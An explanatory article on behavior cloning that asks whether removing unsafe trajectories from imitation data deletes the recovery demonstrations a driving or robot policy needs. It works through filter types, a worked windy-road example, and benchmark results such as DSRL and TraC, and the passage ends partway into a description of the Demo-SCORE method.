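# Removing unsafe trajectories from imitation data and the loss of recovery demonstrations

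## Behavior cloning and why it needs examples of recovery

Behavior cloning trains a machine to act by having it copy recorded actions. A person performs a task many times while sensors record the surroundings and the person's actions, and a learning algorithm then fits a model that predicts the action from the surroundings. Behavior cloning is one of the two main branches of imitation learning, and the other tries to infer the person's goal from the recordings. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that showing a robot what to do can be easier or safer than programming the task by hand, writing a numerical reward that captures it, or letting the robot explore on its own.

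The recordings usually include mistakes, such as a driver drifting out of the lane or a robot operator dropping an object. A developer who wants a safe machine has an obvious reason to delete these episodes. But some of them also show how a skilled person recovered, and without them the machine may have no example to copy when it gets into trouble itself.

### Learning to steer from recorded driving

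Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a neural network at NVIDIA to steer a car from camera images. They mounted three cameras behind the windshield and recorded video along with the driver's steering, mostly in central New Jersey. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving. They wrote each steering command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in meters, because r becomes infinite on a straight road while 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns. They kept only the stretches in which the driver was staying in a lane, discarding lane changes and turns, and sampled the remaining video at ten frames a second, pairing each image with its steering command.

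A recorded drive of this kind is a trajectory, which is a sequence of states, each followed by the action the driver took. A state is the situation at one moment. The camera image captures only part of it and does not show, for example, how well the tires grip. The driver is the demonstrator and the network is the imitator. The imitator learns a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state.

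Training adjusts the policy until it makes the recorded actions as probable as it can. Write the recorded pairs as (s₁, a₁) to (s_N, a_N), and write π_θ(a | s) for the probability that a policy with adjustable parameters θ gives to action a in state s. Behavior cloning looks for the θ that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

A policy that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.5 scores about −0.7 on that pair, while one that gives it 0.01 scores about −4.6. The formula therefore heavily penalizes a policy that treats the driver's actual action as very unlikely. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) flip the sign of the same objective to make it a loss to minimize, and add the recent history and the task instruction to the policy's input.

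Bojarski and colleagues minimized the average squared gap between the network's steering command and the desired one. This is equivalent to maximizing the log-probability of the recorded steering if the policy is a bell curve of fixed width centered on the network's output. In that case, the log-probability (strictly, the log of a probability density) is a constant minus a multiple of the squared gap.

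The formula sums only over recorded states. It also has no term for what happened after each action, so a steering command that put the car in a ditch counts as much as one that got it home safely.

### Why a close copy can still leave the road

When a policy steers a car, each output helps determine the next image it receives, so a mistake can change its later inputs. In most prediction problems, the first mistake does little harm because it doesn't affect what comes next. For example, a program that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph.

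Suppose the network steers slightly too far left on a straight road. A moment later the car is ten centimeters left of the line human drivers usually follow, and the camera image differs slightly from those in the training data. The network's prediction for this image is probably a little worse. If the new error is also to the left, the car drifts further, the lane markings appear at an angle found in few or no training images, and the prediction worsens again. The car is now in an off-distribution state, meaning one unlike those in the training data. States can be off-distribution to different degrees, from barely, when the car is ten centimeters off the usual line, to clearly, when two wheels are on the grass.

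This process is called compounding error. Small mistakes carry the imitator into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger mistakes that carry it further out. Because the errors grow, the result is worse than if errors of constant size added up. Theorists have worked out bounds on how fast this can happen. Gammelli and colleagues describe it as a case of covariate shift, a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it encounters in use. Imitation is distinctive because the model's own errors produce the mismatch.

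So a policy can match held-out recordings very closely and still fail to keep a car on the road. Gao and colleagues make the same point about robots in general. They cite a comparison of six learning algorithms on eight manipulation tasks, five simulated and three real, in which low error on held-out demonstrations did not guarantee success at the task.

The NVIDIA team therefore tested the network by letting it drive. Their simulator took a recorded video, applied the network's steering to a model of the car, and redrew the next frame to show the view from the car's new position. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a meter from the lane center, the simulator counted one human intervention and put the car back. The team counted each intervention as six seconds, so ten interventions in 600 seconds would mean that the car had driven itself 90 percent of the time. On real roads, Bojarski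 and colleagues reported that the car drove itself about 98 percent of the time on a typical local drive, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

That network did not learn from human driving alone, which the team considered "not sufficient". The network must also learn to recover from mistakes, or the car will slowly drift off the road. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University had already made the same point in *ALVINN*, the 1988 paper that introduced his neural network for steering a converted van. He warned that a network learning from real images needed examples of returning to the road center after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

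The first version of ALVINN learned to recover from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, which showed the road in many positions and orientations, each paired with the curve that would bring the van back to the center. Drawing the scenes was slow, and their differences from real roads hurt the driving, so Pomerleau switched to training on a live human driver. This removed the recovery examples. As Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), a person steers down the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of being anywhere else. Recordings of a steadier driver cover an even narrower band of road.

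Both teams manufactured the missing examples. Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in software to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be off its line by up to 1.75 meters, and altered the steering to match. Bojarski and colleagues made theirs with two side cameras and image warping, and set the steering to return the car to its proper position within two seconds. Neither paper reports a drive by a network trained without the altered images, so the engineers' diagnosis of drift is very plausible, but these papers don't show how large the drift was.

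### Recovery and correction

A drifting car has one obvious way out, which is to steer back to the middle of the lane, but a robot arm often has two. Gao and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place, and whose gripper closes without securing the cup. If a person takes over the controls at this point, she can open the gripper, lift the arm to where it hovered before the attempt, and go in again, which is called a recovery. Or she can continue from the gripper's current position and work the fingers around the tilted cup until they hold it, which is called a correction.

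*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the difference between recovery and correction. Suppose a person takes over at step t of a task that the full demonstrations complete in H steps. Her actions are a recovery if they end in a state from the distribution the demonstrations visit between step 0 and step t, and a correction if they end in a state from the distribution visited between step t + 1 and step H. Both start in trouble and end in a state the demonstrations cover, so they differ only in whether that state comes earlier or later in the task. Because real demonstrations run at different speeds, "earlier" has to refer to the order of the work rather than the step count. In driving, the distinction nearly vanishes, since the middle of the lane looks much the same before and after a drift, and steering back to it is usually just called recovery.

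Hu and colleagues argue that in many tasks recovery is easier to learn than finishing the step, even though it undoes progress and would lower a recording's score for speed. They reason that recovery takes less precision because the arm can start again from many positions, while few positions count as finishing the step. They also point out that recovery returns the policy to familiar states, where it has the most training data. Their experiments with real robots apply this reasoning, but the definitions don't depend on it holding in every task.

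Recoveries and corrections are both scarce in ordinary data. People who record demonstrations try to do the task well, so the data leans toward clean successes. Hu and colleagues examined a one percent sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot episodes, and found at least one recovery in only 3.68 percent of episodes and at least one correction in 16.58 percent. The sample is small, and counting episodes does not measure how many seconds of each behavior the data contains. Still, if the proportions are roughly right, a developer has few recoveries even before removing any data.

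### What goes when a bad trajectory goes

In a hypothetical 40-second drive, the driver holds her lane for 20 seconds, then glances at her phone, and the car drifts toward the guard rail for three seconds. She looks up, spends four seconds steering firmly back, and drives normally for the remaining 13. At ten frames a second, the drive produces 400 pairs of image and steering, of which 330 show ordinary driving, 30 show the drift, and 40 show the return.

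Suppose a safety check flags the drive because the car came too close to the rail. Deleting the drive removes the 30 pairs from the slide, which the imitator shouldn't copy, but it also removes the 40 pairs from the return. The ordinary driving is easy to replace from other drives. But if no other driver in the collection came that near a guard rail, the imitator loses its only examples of what to do there. Keeping the drive also has a drawback, because the training objective rewards copying the slide as much as copying the return.

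Removing unsafe trajectories poses a dilemma because a dangerous trajectory may contain both the action that caused the danger and the only demonstration of how to recover from it.

Some unsafe trajectories can be removed without losing a recovery demonstration. If a driver hits the rail without trying to steer away, the drive contains a mistake but no recovery, so an imitator that only copies actions loses little when that drive is removed. How often removed trajectories contain recoveries also depends on what the filter checks. A filter that checked whether the driver arrived safely would have kept the 40-second drive. Some failed episodes teach nothing about behavior. Gao and colleagues contrast a dropped cup with a frozen camera. Either can spoil an episode, but only the dropped cup carries information about how the robot acted.

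Cutting only the 30 bad pairs sometimes works, but somebody has to decide where the mistake begins and ends, which is harder than noticing that a drive came too close to a rail. It is unclear, for example, whether the driver was already at fault when she reached for the phone with the car still centered. When a person took over from a machine partway through, the handover is a natural place to cut, and Gao and colleagues recommend separately marking the stretches before, during and after such an intervention. However, an ordinary recording of one person driving has no handover to guide the cut.

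Pomerleau's training data had too few examples of bad positions and some examples of bad actions. His network learned from a rolling store of 200 road scenes, and every cycle replaced 15 of them with new ones. Ten of the discarded scenes were those the network already handled best, so that long straight stretches would not crowd out the curves. He picked the other five at random, to keep the store from filling up with moments when the human driver had briefly steered the wrong way. An unsafe trajectory can contain, within a few seconds, both the good actions from bad positions that an imitator needs and the bad actions from good positions that it is better off without.

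Researchers have answered the dilemma in four ways. The first is filtering, where they train only on trajectories that pass a test of safety or success. In the version Gammelli and colleagues describe, they rank trajectories by total reward and keep the top few percent. The second is to collect human recovery data by letting the imitator act until it gets into difficulty and recording how a person gets it out. The third is to generate recovery data by altering clean recordings so that they appear to start in trouble and changing the actions to lead back, much as Pomerleau did with his shifted road images. The fourth is outcome labeling, where they keep every trajectory, give the policy the result of each one as an extra input during training, and set that input to a good result when they use the policy.

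## What each kind of filter removes

How much recovery behavior an imitator loses depends on the test each trajectory has to pass, and on whether the filter deletes all of a failing trajectory or only part of it. Two developers can both describe their data as "clean" when one has deleted the crashes and the other has deleted every drive in which the car left its lane.

### Five ways to filter

The simplest filter keeps a trajectory if it ended in success. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a current version, in which a robot attempts a task 20 times and the researchers retrain the policy on the attempts that reached the goal. After 20 such rounds, the training set contains the original expert demonstrations and every success among the 400 attempts. The filter checks only the ending, so it would keep a drive in which the car scraped along a guard rail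 and then arrived.

In *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), the person operating the robot marked each episode as a success or not. The team counted about 76,000 successes and also released roughly 16,000 unsuccessful episodes, which the dataset's stated size excludes. For *MolmoAct2* (2026), a robot model, researchers kept only *DROID*'s successes, which removed roughly one recording in six. They then cut out the stretches in which the robot was idle and ended up with 74,604 episodes. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work by typing commands, raises a similar worry about software, since keeping only successful runs can remove the failed installations and rollbacks from which an agent would learn to diagnose a problem.

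A filter by safety cost adds up the violations along the way. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of learning safe behavior from fixed recordings. Each step t has a cost c_t, which is above zero when the step breaks a safety rule, and the cost of a trajectory τ with H steps is

$$C(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t$$

The filter keeps the trajectory only if C(τ) is no higher than a limit κ. If every step outside the lane adds one point to C(τ), κ = 0 removes any drive that leaves the lane even briefly, while κ = 10 allows a short drift and the steering that ended it. The filter applies κ to each trajectory, which is stricter than Liu and colleagues' requirement that a safe policy stay within κ on average over many episodes.

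A filter by return keeps the top k percent of trajectories by total reward. Gammelli and colleagues discount the rewards in that total, multiplying a reward t steps into the episode by γᵗ, where γ ≤ 1. The reward may have nothing to do with safety. If it favors speed, a driver who slows down to steer back from the road edge loses reward.

Some teams use cruder measures, such as length. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), a set of lessons from a robot-learning competition, describes how the team NUS-CLEAR dropped unusually short and unusually long demonstrations. A person who fumbles and tries again takes longer than one who succeeds at once, so a length cutoff may unintentionally remove many recoveries. Developers also combine filters. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discards trajectories over a cost limit, then keeps the highest-return fraction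 of the rest.

A filter by demonstrator keeps or drops everything a given person recorded. Khazatsky and colleagues logged an ID for each of their 50 data collectors, so a developer could filter DROID this way. But a demonstrator can be more skilled in some parts of an environment than in others, so Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate each person's skill state by state instead of giving them a single grade. A nervous driver who drifts a lot may be a poor model on a straight road and still have the most practice steering back from the edge. Dropping all her data would remove those recoveries along with the poor driving.

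A segment-level filter cuts out part of a trajectory and keeps the rest. It can save a recovery that a whole-trajectory filter would delete, but only if its criterion doesn't flag the recovery itself. *SCIZOR* (2025) compares the progress a robot seems to make over a short stretch with the time elapsed, and removes the steps where progress lags too far behind. A recovery undoes progress, so this filter could well delete it.

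Gammelli and colleagues describe another measure, the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the average action in the same state. Steering back from the edge has a high advantage because it is compared with the other things the driver might do at the edge, not with driving safely in the lane. Calculating the advantage requires an estimate of what those other actions would have led to.

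Safe segments of unsafe trajectories may also be worse training data than they appear. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), cloning safe trajectories produced safe behavior on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but cloning safe segments did so on only 2, possibly because a segment without violations can still lead up to one, as when a driver approaches a bend too fast.

### A thousand drives on a windy road

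We can count what each filter removes using an invented example. Drivers record 1,000 drives, each lasting 100 steps unless the car crashes. At each step in the lane center, a gust pushes the car to the road edge with probability 0.01. From the edge, the driver returns to the center on the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise crashes.

The chance of getting through 100 steps without a gust is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366, so about 366 drives never touch the edge. The other 634 do, most of them once or twice, and about 94 of those crash. Nine escape attempts succeed for every one that fails, so the recordings also contain about 840 recoveries.

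The table gives the expected counts after each filter. Return here is the number of steps the car spent in the lane center, and all drivers are equally skilled.

| Filter | Drives kept | Recoveries kept | Crashes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 840 | 94 |
| Outcome: drop the crashes | 906 | 800 | 0 |
| Cost: no step at the edge | 366 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost: at most one step at the edge, and no crash | 703 | 333 | 0 |
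| Return: top 10 percent | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Demonstrator: drop one driver in ten | 900 | 760 | 84 |
| Segment: cut the failed escape from each crash | 1,000 (94 shortened) | 840 | 0 |

Dropping the crashes removes only about 40 recoveries, from drives in which the driver recovered at least once before crashing. It also removes every failed escape from the edge, which made up one escape in ten in the original data. If those crashes were due to luck, such as a patch of ice, the driver steered the same way in failed and successful escapes, so an imitator that only copies the steering loses little. But anyone who used the filtered drives to estimate how dangerous the edge is would conclude that it isn't dangerous. The method in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* partly separates imitation from risk estimation. It clones its policy from the filtered trajectories,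 learns a separate estimate of cost from the training set, and uses that estimate to pick a lower-cost action as a fallback.

Dropping every drive that touches the edge removes all the recoveries. The return filter has no rule about the edge, but it also removes all the recoveries until k passes 36 percent, because the 366 drives that never touch the edge all score 100 and every other drive scores less.

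A looser cost limit keeps a fair number of recoveries, but if it counted only steps at the edge and not the crash itself, it would also admit about 63 drives that crashed on their first visit to the edge. A drive that ends early has little time to accumulate cost. Of the 703 drives with at most one edge step and no crash, the top half by return never left the center, so also filtering by return removes every recovery that the looser limit kept.

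Suppose that an imitator trained without any recoveries escapes from the edge only half the time. At each step in the center, it has a chance of about 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, of starting an excursion that ends in a crash. Over 100 steps, it would crash in about 39 percent of drives, against 9.4 percent for the driver it copied. Without wind, neither would crash if the imitator made no errors of its own, so a developer who tested only in calm weather would not see the difference.

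### When the driver is the one causing trouble

The windy road example puts filtering at a disadvantage, because gusts occur regardless of the training data. In real recordings, drivers cause some excursions themselves, and an imitator that never sees those may not learn to cause them.

Suppose that, at each step, the car has a chance c of reaching the edge because of the driver's choice, such as glancing at her phone, a chance g because of a gust, and a chance e because of an error by the imitator. An imitator trained on all the drives copies the driver's habits, so it reaches the edge at a rate of c + g + e per step. If it then escapes with probability r, it crashes at a rate of (c + g + e)(1 − r) per step.

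An imitator trained only on drives that never touched the edge hasn't learned the risky choices and gets there at a rate of g + e. But it has seen no recoveries, so it escapes with some lower probability r₀ and crashes at a rate of (g + e)(1 − r₀). Filtering lowers the crash rate only if

$$(g+e)(1-r_0) < (c+g+e)(1-r)$$

Dividing both sides by (c + g + e)(1 − r₀) gives

$$\frac{g+e}{c+g+e} < \frac{1-r}{1-r_0}$$

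The left side is the share of excursions that would happen whatever the imitator learned from the driver. The right side is the imitator's chance of crashing from the edge if it has recovery data, divided by its chance without that data. With r = 0.9 and r₀ = 0.5, the right side is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. So the driver's own choices must cause more than 80 percent of the excursions, with gusts and imitation errors causing the rest.

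For example, if the unfiltered imitator has ten excursions in every thousand steps, it crashes on one of them. If the driver's choices caused seven of the ten, the filtered imitator has only three excursions but crashes on half of them, so crashes rise from 1 to 1.5 per thousand steps. If her choices caused nine, the filtered imitator has one excursion and averages 0.5 crashes per thousand steps, half the unfiltered rate.

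The 80 percent figure depends heavily on the escape rates. If the imitator can get back from the edge 80 percent of the time without having seen it done (r₀ = 0.8), perhaps because the steering it learned in the lane carries over, the drivers' choices need to cause only half the excursions. If the drivers recover 99 percent of the time (r = 0.99) and r₀ is 0.5 as before, their choices must cause 98 percent. Deleting recoveries is therefore harder to justify when the drivers are better at them.

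All this assumes small rates, so that the car spends almost no time at the edge and rarely has several excursions in one drive. It also assumes that the unfiltered imitator copies c and r exactly, that the filter reduces c to zero, that e stays the same, and that an excursion is equally hard to escape whatever caused it. Some of these assumptions make filtering look better than it is. If a driver glances at her phone but doesn't drift, the glance stays in the filtered data, so the imitator may still learn it. An imitator trained on 366 drives instead of 1,000 will also probably make more errors of its own.

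The assumption about r has the opposite effect. An imitator shown a few messy recoveries is unlikely to copy them perfectly. If it escapes only 70 percent of the time after seeing them, and 50 percent otherwise, the driver's choices need to cause just over 40 percent of the excursions for filtering to help. *How to Better Train VLAs* makes a related practical point about developers who have only a small set of demonstrations for adapting a robot. The bad behavior can fill much of a flawed episode and the recovery only a little of it, in which case keeping the episode may do more harm than good. In the inequality, this corresponds to having too few recoveries to raise r much above r₀.

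Dropping only the crashes is a much milder step. Nine excursions in ten end in a recovery, so the remaining drives still show the driver choosing the edge at about nine-tenths of the original rate. The imitator keeps its escape rate r and crashes at a rate of about (0.9c + g + e)(1 − r). Under the same assumptions, this is never higher than the crash rate from using all the data, and at most a tenth lower. An outcome filter therefore loses few recoveries but does little to remove risky habits that usually end safely. It would help more if the crashes came from bad steering at the edge, because it would then remove the bad steering too.

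### How many recoveries there are to lose

On the windy road, about 59 percent of the drives that don't crash contain at least one recovery. In the one percent sample of DROID that Hu and colleagues examined, the figures were 3.68 percent for recoveries and 16.58 percent for corrections.

Hu and colleagues don't explain how they drew or labeled the episodes. The two percentages fit 28 and 126 episodes out of 760, which is one percent of DROID's 76,000 successes. If that is the sample, an outcome filter had already removed the failures before the episodes were counted. But a somewhat larger sample that included failures would fit the same percentages. With only 28 recoveries, the true share of recoveries could easily be anywhere from about 2.6 to 5.3 percent, even if they sampled at random.

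If the 3.68 percent figure is accurate, about 2,800 of DROID's 76,000 episodes contain a recovery. DROID covers 86 kinds of task, so an even spread would give each about 33 such episodes to cover every way that task can go wrong. A further filter on length or progress could easily remove most of them.

Nobody has published a matching count for the 16,000 unsuccessful episodes, which may well contain recoveries too. If an operator loses her grip on a cup, lifts the arm, tries again and then knocks the cup off the table, the failed episode still contains a usable recovery. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, recommends that future datasets record when a failure began, what caused it, what the operator did to recover and whether that worked. A developer could use these labels to count the recoveries a filter would delete. If episodes are marked only as successes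 or failures, she would have to review them herself to get that count.

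## The case for training only on safe and successful trajectories

Losing recovery demonstrations matters only if the imitator gets into situations it must recover from. A developer who filters out unsafe trajectories expects that a policy trained on careful driving, for example, will drive carefully and so will seldom need to steer back from a guard rail. A short mathematical argument supports this expectation, and filtering usually lowers safety costs on a large set of simulated tasks.

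### If the copy is close enough

Suppose a driver and her imitator each drive the same road a great many times. Some trajectories come up often and others rarely, so each of them has a probability distribution over whole trajectories. Write P for the driver's distribution and Q for the imitator's. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap in the probabilities they give to any event A:

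$$\delta = \sup_{A}\,\lvert P(A)-Q(A)\rvert$$

An event here is any set of trajectories, such as all those that contain a crash. It follows directly that

$$Q(\text{crash}) \le P(\text{crash}) + \delta$$

If the driver crashes in 1 percent of drives and δ is 0.02, the imitator crashes in at most 3 percent. The same 2-point limit on the increase holds for any other event, such as running a red light or hitting a cyclist, so the developer doesn't have to list the dangerous events in advance. Similarly, if an episode's safety cost can't exceed B, the imitator's average safety cost is at most δB above the driver's.

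Filtering changes the distribution that the imitator tries to match. Once the developer has deleted every drive with a crash, crashes have probability zero in the filtered distribution, so an imitator within δ of that distribution crashes with probability at most δ. Without the filter, even a perfect imitator would crash as often as the driver.

The argument is strongest when the recordings mix careful and reckless drivers. If one driver keeps to the speed limit and another always breaks it, deleting the speeding drives leaves exactly the careful driver's behavior, which a policy can in principle reproduce.

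The argument works badly when luck decides which drives are clean. On the windy road, only about 366 drives in 1,000 never touch the edge. No policy can stop the gusts, so any imitator will reach the edge in at least 63.4 percent of its drives, while the filtered recordings never show the edge. δ is therefore at least 0.634, so the argument can at best limit the crash rate to 63.4 percent, which is useless. The argument works much better when only the 94 crashes are deleted. An imitator that drove just like the original drivers would then have a δ of 0.094 from the remaining drives, which correctly limits its crash rate to 9.4 percent.

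Even a small δ can be large compared with the probability of a rare disaster. If the driver crashes once in a million drives and δ is 0.01, the imitator could crash about once in a hundred, ten thousand times as often. The size of δ also doesn't depend on how bad a deviation is. An imitator that brakes slightly late in 1 percent of drives can have the same δ as one that swerves into oncoming traffic in 1 percent.

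A developer also cannot determine δ from the training error, and δ can grow with the length of the episode. The argument is therefore a reason to expect clean data to help, but developers can only find out how much by running experiments.

### All the data against the safe data

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Their benchmark, DSRL, has 38 tasks from three simulators. In the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks, robots do things like reach a goal while avoiding hazards or run without breaking a speed limit. In the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, robots run or circle inside a boundary. The nine MetaDrive tasks involve driving on three kinds of road with three levels of traffic.

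Liu and colleagues generated the demonstrations with reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. They trained the algorithms under cost limits that they gradually raised or lowered, and recorded the attempts. After removing near-duplicates, they had more than 75,000 trajectories.

For each task, they trained one clone on all the trajectories and another only on those whose total cost was within the limit κ. They scored each clone by its normalized cost,

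$$\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}$$

where C_π is the clone's average cost per episode and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A score above 1 means the clone is unsafe. They also put rewards on a scale where 0 is the lowest return recorded for the task and 1 is the highest. Each result averages three cost limits, three training runs and 20 test episodes.

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) gives the averages for each simulator. Its cloning results match DSRL's almost exactly, so they are probably the same results and not an independent replication.

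| Simulator | Cost, all data | Cost, safe data | Reward, all data | Reward, safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | 3.03 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | 3.36 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 2.06 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

In DSRL's results, filtering cut the average cost by about three quarters, and cost fell on 37 of the 38 tasks. Clones trained on all the data stayed within the cost limit on 7 tasks, while those trained only on safe data did so on 31, including the same 7.

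Reward usually fell as well, and in the driving tasks it fell by more than half. Some of the safety gain there could come from the car doing less, since a car that makes little progress may have fewer chances to break a rule. But that can't be the whole explanation elsewhere. For the simulated walking robot Walker2d, reward stayed at 0.79 while cost dropped from 3.88 to 0.04, and for the four-legged robot Ant, reward stayed at 0.98 while cost dropped from 3.72 to 0.29.

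In both of those tasks, the safety rule is a speed limit. A robot exceeds it mainly because of the actions its policy selects, not because of outside disturbances, so filtering should outperform other approaches here.

### Where filtering fell short

The DSRL paper says the safe-data clones stay below the limit on every task, but its table shows seven exceptions. Three are only slightly over the limit, with costs between 1.07 and 1.10. The worst of the other exceptions in SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym is a task where a car drives in circles inside a boundary. Filtering lowered its cost from 6.44 to 3.38, still far over the limit.

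The safe-data clone scored 0.84 on an almost identical car task in BulletSafetyGym. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from episode length, since the SafetyGymnasium version has longer episodes with shorter time steps. That would fit the worry that δ grows with episode length, although the simulators may also differ in other ways.

The most troubling exception is a driving task called "hardsparse", which has the hardest roads and the lightest traffic. Filtering raised the cost from 1.8 to 3.25 and cut the reward from 0.42 to 0.17, so the filtered clone was both less safe and worse at driving.

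Nobody has established why. The filter may have deleted the recoveries that a car needs on a hard road, it may have left too few drives to learn from, or the data may be faulty. The hard roads alone don't explain it, because filtering lowered cost on the same kind of road with more traffic, from 1.77 to 0.40 in medium traffic and from 1.33 to 0.22 in dense traffic.

Bad luck in a single training run is not a very convincing explanation either. Gong and colleagues report a spread of only 0.1 around the filtered clone's average of 3.25, so its results were consistently bad. The all-data clone had a spread of 1.69, nearly as large as its average of 1.8, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Counting the safe drives and recoveries in the public datasets might settle the question.

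This one task also distorts the driving average. Without it, the filtered clones' average cost in MetaDrive would be 0.24 instead of 0.58.

The 37 successes should also be discounted somewhat, because a trajectory could break the rules many times and still count as "safe" in DSRL. The cost limits were 10, 20 and 40 in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium. Many of the retained trajectories probably show a robot crossing a boundary and coming back. The results therefore support filtering with a fairly loose cost limit, but they provide little evidence about deleting every drive that leaves the lane.

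Liu and colleagues' data also makes filtering easier. They recorded programs trained under many different cost limits, so choosing low-cost trajectories tends to pick out the more careful programs, which is close to the best case for the total variation argument. Human drives would be harder to separate if the same person were careful for most of an hour and careless for ten seconds.

Filtering also leaves less data, which can itself make the trained policy less safe. When Liu and colleagues trained on different fractions of the DSRL trajectories, most of the algorithms they tested had lower costs with more data.

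### Deleting the tempting trajectories

A developer who accepts the case for filtering still has to choose what to filter by. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared five clones on five of the running and circling tasks, with a limit of 10 penalty points. The robot receives one point for each step outside the boundary and, in the running tasks, one for each step over a speed limit. Rewards range from 0 to 100.

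| Training data | Average cost | Average reward | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trajectories | 0.39 | 71.0 | 5 of 5 |
| All trajectories | 1.03 | 78.8 | 3 of 5 |
| Trajectories near the cost limit | 1.14 | 79.5 | 3 of 5 |
| Trajectories with nearly the best reward for their cost | 2.24 | 88.9 | 0 of 5 |
| High-cost trajectories | 3.29 | 84.5 | 0 of 5 |

The clone trained on the most rewarding trajectories earned the highest reward but exceeded the limit on every task. Filtering trajectories by return could have the same result wherever dangerous behavior increases the return.

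The safe clone didn't have the lowest cost on every task. When a simulated car drove in circles, the clone trained on everything had a cost of 0.62 and the safe clone 0.74. When a drone flew in circles, the clone trained on trajectories near the limit had a cost of 0.24 and the safe clone 0.56. All four costs are within the limit, so filtering didn't make the clone unsafe on either task, but adding riskier trajectories can sometimes lower the cost. On the drone's other task, the safe clone's cost was much lower, at zero compared with 3.57 for the near-limit clone.

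In the same paper, Liu and colleagues tried a narrower filter that deleted a trajectory only if it was over the cost limit and earned more reward than the trajectories right at the limit. Dangerous trajectories with low rewards stayed in. They then trained three algorithms on two tasks, all of which maximize reward without taking cost into account.

One of these was the Decision Transformer, which takes a desired return as input and predicts actions to match it. Its average cost fell from 3.58 to 0.97, while its reward hardly changed (72.6 to 72.57). For the other two algorithms, cost fell from 4.2 to 0.85 and from 1.08 to 0.28, though both lost some reward.

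DSRL reports a similar pattern with a cruder filter. Removing the higher-reward trajectories from the high-cost half of the data tended to reduce costs. Removing them from the low-cost half instead, which left mostly high-cost examples of how to earn a high reward, usually raised costs in BulletSafetyGym.

This narrow filter might keep many recoveries. If a driver drifts toward the rail and slows down to steer back, the drive is both unsafe and low in reward, so it would stay in the data. However, the method suits algorithms that maximize reward, since this discourages them from imitating that drive as a whole. Plain behavior cloning would copy the drift along with the recovery.

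### Using bad trajectories as warnings

Gong and colleagues make the strongest challenge to filtering on DSRL's own tasks. Their method, TraC, sorts trajectories into a desirable set, which contains the most rewarding of the safe ones, and an undesirable set, which contains all the unsafe ones and sometimes the least rewarding safe ones. It first clones the whole dataset to get a reference policy, π_ref. It then trains a new policy π, giving each trajectory τ the score

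$$\psi(\tau,\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where α is a positive constant and γ, which is at most 1, gives later steps less weight. The score is positive when the new policy is more likely than the reference policy to take the recorded actions. Training pushes the score up for desirable trajectories and down for undesirable ones. The bad data therefore acts as a warning, where a filter would have thrown it away.

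In the driving tasks, TraC averaged a reward of 0.53 and a cost of 0.55, compared with 0.18 and 0.58 for cloning the safe data. TraC also did better on both measures in BulletSafetyGym, with a reward of 0.61 and a cost of 0.52. In SafetyGymnasium, its reward was higher than the safe clone's (0.40 against 0.34), but so was its cost (0.92 against 0.75). On "hardsparse", the task where filtering had worsened results, TraC scored 0.64. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which takes a target cost as an input and also learns from unsafe trajectories, scored 0.41.

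So unsafe data can contain useful information that a filter discards. But TraC's results don't show that the useful part is the recoveries. The score adds up every step of a trajectory, so if a driver in an unsafe trajectory drifts toward the rail and steers back, training discourages both the drift and the steering. TraC sometimes scores shorter segments, which could separate the two, but each segment keeps the label of the trajectory it came from. If anything, this is worse for learning recoveries than filtering, which removes them from the data but doesn't train the policy against them.

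Gong and colleagues also trained TraC on each of its two trajectory sets alone, in three tasks. With only the desirable set, it earned high rewards at fairly low costs, and adding the undesirable set gave the best results. With only the undesirable set, rewards were very low and costs were sometimes very high, because the policy learned what to avoid without learning what to do instead. Most of the performance came from the desirable trajectories, which supports filtering as a simple first step.

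### Demonstrations that a robot can't copy

The total variation argument assumes that the imitator can closely match the demonstrator's behavior. A robot may be unable to, even when every demonstration succeeds. For example, a person might pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl and place it safely in a rack, while a robot that tries the same grip keeps dropping it.

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, built a filter called Demo-SCORE for this problem. It uses the robot's own attempts to find out which demonstrations are worth copying:

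1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
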